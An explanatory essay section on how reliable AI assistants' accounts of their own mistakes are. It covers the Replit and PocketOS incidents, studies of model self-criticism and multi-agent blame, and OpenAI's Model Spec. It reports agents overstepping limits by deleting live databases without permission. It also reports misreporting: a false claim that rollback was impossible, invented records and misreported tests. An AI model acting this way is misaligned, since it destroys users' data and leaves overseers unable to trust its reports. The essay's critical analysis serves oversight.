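Records have gaps too. ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that has grown too long, according to an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). The user may not know which parts the model can still access. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can also insert messages under the assistant's name that no model wrote, so "as I told you earlier" could be wrong even if the assistant has read the conversation correctly. Users also can't see the reasoning that some models write before they answer, except perhaps in summary.

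### Replit's agent and the rollback

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation that followed.

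The agent admitted running the command without permission and wrote that it had "panicked" when a query came back empty. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he tried and it worked. Lemkin also complained that the agent had filled a database with invented people and misreported test results.

The evidence for the missing data and the command didn't depend on the agent's word. The rollback claim rested on the agent's word alone until Lemkin tested it and found it false. Nobody can test whether the agent panicked. Panic is a familiar human reason for doing something stupid, which makes the explanation easy to believe, but the screenshots show only that the agent used the word afterwards.

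The false claim about the rollback could have done the most harm, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that could still be recovered. An assistant that hasn't tried a rollback should write "I don't know whether a rollback will work" and suggest trying it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These changes addressed a problem that the agent's account had left out, which was that Replit had built a product in which a coding agent could reach live data with only a written instruction to prevent it.

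### The PocketOS confession

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 it was using the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, the agent was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds, Crane wrote, and it erased both the live database and the backups.

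When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, done something destructive that nobody had asked for, and not read Railway's documentation first. Crane and many of the news reports called this a confession.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The agent told Railway to delete the volume | The command, which Crane published, and the missing data |
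| Nobody had asked it to | Crane's account of the task |
| Its instructions forbade destructive actions without a request | The instructions |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only the test version | The agent's word |

The list of broken rules was probably the most reliable part of the confession, because the agent could compare its instructions with what it had done. But the list doesn't show that the agent considered the rules before it acted and ignored them, or that it guessed. The agent may never have produced any reasoning about the live database, and "I guessed" would still be a natural thing to write after Crane told it what had happened.

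The confession dealt with the agent's conduct and left out several decisions by people and companies:

- PocketOS had left an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file the agent could read. Crane said that someone had created it to manage web addresses and that he hadn't known it could delete data.
- Railway had given such tokens broad powers. Its system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and it stored the backups in the same volume as the data.
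- Cursor's safeguards against destructive commands did not stop this one.

Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that this kind of deletion no longer takes effect immediately. Unlike the agent's remorse, this change will protect other customers from other agents.

In Elish's moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame. A confession like this one can instead protect several companies by putting the blame on the agent. Crane didn't accept that and complained at length about Railway and Cursor. A less technical customer who read only the confession might have concluded that a careless agent was the whole problem.

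### Good self-criticism from a poor judge

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found little support for the idea that a model which criticises itself well has understood its mistake. Lee gave six models three short answers that students had written by hand to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45, and state how confident they were. The boy had written the most formal answer and the man the most casual one, about ice hockey tickets, so a model that relied on stereotypes would match them incorrectly.

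In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed who had written what and asked the model to explain its choices. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the models saw the answers with no added context:

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
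| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate model and the most confident, yet it was by far the most likely to mention stereotyping. In the passages Lee read, it used the word to describe its own reasoning. It also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

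DeepSeek had more mistakes to explain than most of the others, which could account for some of its self-criticism. But GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and mentioned stereotypes only twice. A user therefore can't infer much from whether an assistant criticizes itself.

Only 4 of the 603 explanations blamed something external, such as a misleading text, and 3 of those came from DeepSeek. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the models also had to explain their choices when they had got everything right. Claude Fable 5 matched all three answers correctly in 33 of the 36 sessions without added context, so it seldom had a mistake to explain. Lee also identified blame by searching for set phrases, which would miss excuses worded differently.

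Every session started afresh, so DeepSeek couldn't learn from its earlier explanations, and Lee doesn't claim that it failed to. The study used three texts on one topic, which is too few to show how often models misjudge people's ages. But it does show that a model can give a detailed and plausible diagnosis of a mistake and still keep making it.

Stated confidence was no better a guide. It rose with accuracy only for Claude Fable 5, and only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. If the assistant in the survey example had written "I'm confident in these totals", the employee would still have needed to compare 1,250 with 1,000.

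Lee ran into the same problem while doing the research. The AI tools that helped with the code and analysis summarized a code review that never happened, changed the answer key without mentioning it, and offered an invented quotation as evidence. Lee caught these errors by checking the tools' work by hand.

### Splitting the difference

Lee's models explained errors that they had made alone. In joint work, an assistant also has to decide how much of the result was its own doing. Okada and colleagues had pairs of agents, all copies of Llama-3.3-70B, do this. In each round, each agent picked one of nine numbered places to look for food, where a higher number meant more food and a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair then went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the outcome, and each agent rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-step scale from 0 to 1.

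People who had done the same task claimed more credit for successes than blame for attacks, by 0.081 on average. For the agents the difference was 0.031. These were the average shares that humans and agents assigned to themselves:

| | Credit after finding food | Blame after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Human who chose the safer place | 0.469 | 0.300 |
| Agent that chose the safer place | 0.434 | 0.430 |
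| Human who chose the riskier place | 0.656 | 0.619 |
| Agent that chose the riskier place | 0.656 | 0.568 |

The agents may look fairer than people only because they avoided taking a position. They chose the exact middle of the scale in 74% of rounds and never took all the credit or blame. An even split is sensible when both partners chose the same place, but it is too generous to a partner who chose a much riskier one. The cautious humans who accepted only 30% of the blame therefore had some justification. The riskier agents also took somewhat less blame than the riskier humans, so the agents weren't consistently more modest.

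People's ratings had some connection with their behaviour, since those who gave more weight to their partner's preferences also favoured themselves less when dividing credit and blame. For the agents, this link disappeared after accounting for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on agents' own reports to oversee them. However, they tested only one model, which is now fairly old. A person might also get different answers from an assistant, particularly since assistants tend to apologise when users complain.

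An assistant with the same habit might say "We missed the duplicates" even though it wrote the join alone. It can avoid this by stating what it and the user each did and leaving out the percentages.

### Do agents shift blame to others?

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, so one agent can blame another for a mistake. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, from one that certified raw materials to one that took delivery for a shop. Arslan planted a fault, such as a missing document or a quantity that didn't add up, at one of the first five steps. Each agent reported whether anything was wrong and, if so, which step it suspected. In some versions one company owned all six steps, and in others three or six companies shared them.

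At first the agents seemed to be protecting their own companies. They identified the source of a fault much less often when it lay with their own company:

| Agents | Fault in own company's steps | Fault in another company's steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, three companies | 13.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, six companies | 6.1% | 37.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, three companies | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, six companies | 18.5% | 63.8% |

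The agents' position in the chain explained this. An agent at the step where the fault entered saw it in the material it had received, so it suspected an earlier step. Arslan confirmed this with chains owned entirely by one company, where there was no other company to blame. In those chains, the accuracy of agents one step after the fault ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where in the chain the fault was. Results for the same positions were nearly the same in chains with three companies.

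This warning is useful to anyone who suspects that an assistant's account is an excuse. An assistant that blames the double count on "duplicates in the contract list" may have opened the list, found two rows for the same customer and stopped looking. Its statement is as misleading as a deliberate excuse would be, but the helpful response is to ask it to count the rows before and after the join, not to scold it for dodging responsibility.

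The agents also hardly ever indicated uncertainty about which step was at fault. They could leave the suspected step blank, but did so in only 0.2–0.3% of the reports that raised an alarm. When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step in 95% of cases, wherever the fault was.

### When a second AI checks the first

A manager who doubts the assistant's account could ask another assistant to check it. Arslan also tested this, using a different model as an auditor to name the step where the fault entered. In 59.5% of the episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini, none of the agents' reports named the right step. In those episodes, the auditor identified the right step 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Picking one of the five possible steps at random would have been right 20% of the time.

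Most of the damage came from the line in the reports that named the suspected step. When Arslan deleted only that line and left the agents' observations in place, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%. On a sample of these episodes, deleting the line also made stronger auditors more accurate, raising GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%.

Deleting the line has a cost, because the agents are sometimes right. Where one of them had named the right step, the auditor's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 55.7%. Arslan writes the overall effect as:

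$$\Delta = P(\text{wrong})\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} + P(\text{correct})\,\Delta_{\text{correct}}$$

Here *P* is how often the agents' suggestions are wrong or correct, and each *Δ* after it is the change in the auditor's accuracy in those cases. Deleting the line raises accuracy by 41.2 points when the agents are wrong and lowers it by 14.7 when they are correct, so it improves accuracy overall if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. The threshold depends on the task, and in a second simulation, of companies delivering software, the gain was larger and there was no clear loss.

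The auditor also rarely raised a problem that the agents hadn't. It accused nobody in the 7,996 episodes where there was no fault and no agent had raised an alarm. But where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the survey example, the manager should therefore give the second assistant the script and the two tables before showing it the first assistant's explanation. The first assistant can help by separating observations from conclusions. "The join returned 1,250 rows from 1,000 customers" is an observation, while "the contract list is faulty" is a conclusion that might mislead the next reader.

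### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can also train models to report their work properly. OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec. The newest version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five core values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". By that standard, an assistant that can't tell why it wrote a faulty join should say so.

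The rules that matter most for joint work come from several updates:

| Topic | What the Model Spec asks |
|---|---|
| Agreed scope | Take only the actions, intermediate goals and costs that the user has agreed to, openly or by implication |
| Side effects | Cause as little disruption as possible, prefer steps that can be undone, and tell the user about those that can't |
| Records of actions | Make actions legible, so that people can oversee and correct them |
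| Errors and problems | Be truthful about what the model did, and flag any sign that it is misaligned or that oversight has failed |

The first two rules date from September 2025, when OpenAI was preparing for agents that act on their own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the agreed scope to a consultant's contract with a client. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

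In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the October changes. He welcomes the new section on supporting oversight and making actions legible. He is less happy that OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where a user can switch it off with an explicit instruction. Claude Opus told him that this made no practical difference, given what users could already do. There is a reasonable case for the change, since someone clearing out a test folder doesn't want a notice about every file. But a user who switches off the notices may have forgotten doing so by the time the agent deletes something important.

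A separate root-level rule still requires the model to treat its side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Cursor's agent ran on an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's rules did not apply to it, but they show what would have helped PocketOS. A full report after the deletion could not bring the data back, but the agent would have prevented the loss by asking before a step that can't be undone or by staying within the agreed task.

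The new version also changes how OpenAI classifies risks. The old one separated misaligned goals from execution errors. If a user asked the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deleted every file, it had misunderstood the task, which counted as a misaligned goal. A wrong dose in medical advice was an execution error. The new version puts both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept the distinction, which is useful to developers because the two failures need different remedies. But it can be hard to apply after a real incident. To tell whether the agent misunderstood what PocketOS wanted or understood it and chose a bad method, developers need to know what the agent was trying to do, and the main evidence for that is its own account.

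### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) describes a test of 596 short conversations, each checking one of 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that passed |
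|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that did the grading also scored highest. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading instructions against human judgments of sample answers, but a model may still score answers too generously when they resemble its own. They also advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial point counts as much as an important one.

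For the survey report, the bigger problem is that the test covers text conversations and leaves out agents, whose behavior OpenAI measures with internal tests. The employee therefore can't infer from a score of 87% how often an assistant that has edited files for an hour will report everything it did. The test is also older than GPT-5.6 Sol and the October version of the Model Spec.

### Obstacles left out of the report

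An assistant's report can also leave out an obstacle that blocked the work, such as a missing file, and this is harder to notice than a false statement. Suppose the company keeps a separate list of contracts for each region, and the assistant can't open the one for the north. It analyses the other regions and writes "I compared older and newer customers." That is true, but the manager will think the comparison covers the whole country. Even the 2025 version of the Model Spec required the assistant to be explicit when it couldn't carry out an instruction.

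A new model could also take fewer improper actions than the previous one but leave more obstacles out of its reports. A company that counted only improper actions would see the improvement and miss the worse reporting.

A deployer could give the assistant a standing instruction to report such obstacles, and the employee can do something similar by ending the request with "List any file you couldn't open and any step you skipped." The tool log should contain the failed attempt to open the northern list, so somebody else can check this part of the assistant's account.
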